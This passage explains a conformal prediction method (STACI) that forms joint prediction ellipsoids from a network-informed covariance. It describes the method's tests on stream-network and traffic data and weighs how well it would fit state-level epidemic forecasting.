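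Spatio-temporal adaptive conformal inference (STACI) produces a single set for all places together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Conformal Prediction for Stream Networks*, developed it for networks with a direction of flow, such as rivers and roads. (*STACI* (2025) describes a different method with the same acronym.)

The input is the list of errors at all places at one time, written as a vector e after subtracting the average past error at each place. The conformity score is

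eᵀAe, with A = (1 − λ)S⁻¹ + λG⁻¹.

Here S is the covariance matrix of past errors and G is a covariance matrix derived from the network. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the score depends on the network. In G, errors in two places are correlated only if one place is downstream of the other, and the correlation weakens with distance.

Suppose the forecast errors for two states each have a standard deviation of 100 deaths, their correlation is 0.8, and A is the inverse of their covariance matrix. The score is 2.5 if both forecasts are 150 deaths too low, but 22.5 if one is 150 too low and the other 150 too high. For normal errors, an 80% set contains all pairs of errors with a score up to about 3.2, so it includes the first pair and excludes the second. The set is an ellipse stretched along the direction in which the errors usually move together. With more places, it becomes an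 ellipsoid.

ACI then adjusts the level according to whether the ellipsoid contained the whole vector of outcomes. The usual proof applies, so long-run joint coverage approaches its target on any data. Zhang and colleagues also bound the coverage error at a single time, but only if the errors are independent and identically distributed over time, the base forecaster is accurate and the estimate of A stabilizes.

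The tests of STACI used a simulated stream network and traffic data from 12 sensors on a Californian freeway, but no disease data. The target coverage was 95%. In the simulation, using only the sample covariance S gave the smallest prediction sets but left coverage well below the target. Giving S and G equal weight reached the target with sets nearly as small as those from the true covariance. On the traffic data without ACI, adding the network covariance raised coverage from under 87% to above 95%, even with only 100 calibration observations.

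An epidemic version would need a different G, because infections travel in both directions. Some such structure is necessary because a covariance matrix for 50 states has 1,275 separate entries, far too many to estimate from two years of weekly errors. Shared borders may be a poor basis for it, since they did little to help the forecasting models that Lyu and colleagues tested. A simpler choice would be one correlation for all pairs of states and a separate variance for each state. Covariance can also help set an interval for a single site, as Sen and Saha (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*. Their interval has exact coverage if the covariance is correct and the errors have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. They applied the method to air pollution.

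Even with the right covariance, a joint ellipsoid would be hard for state planners to use. For 50 states with normal errors, an 80% ellipsoid extends 7.6 standard deviations from the forecast in each state, while a separate 80% interval extends 1.3. The same multiples apply to the national total, so a planner who needs only the total would get a much narrower interval by running ACI on it directly.
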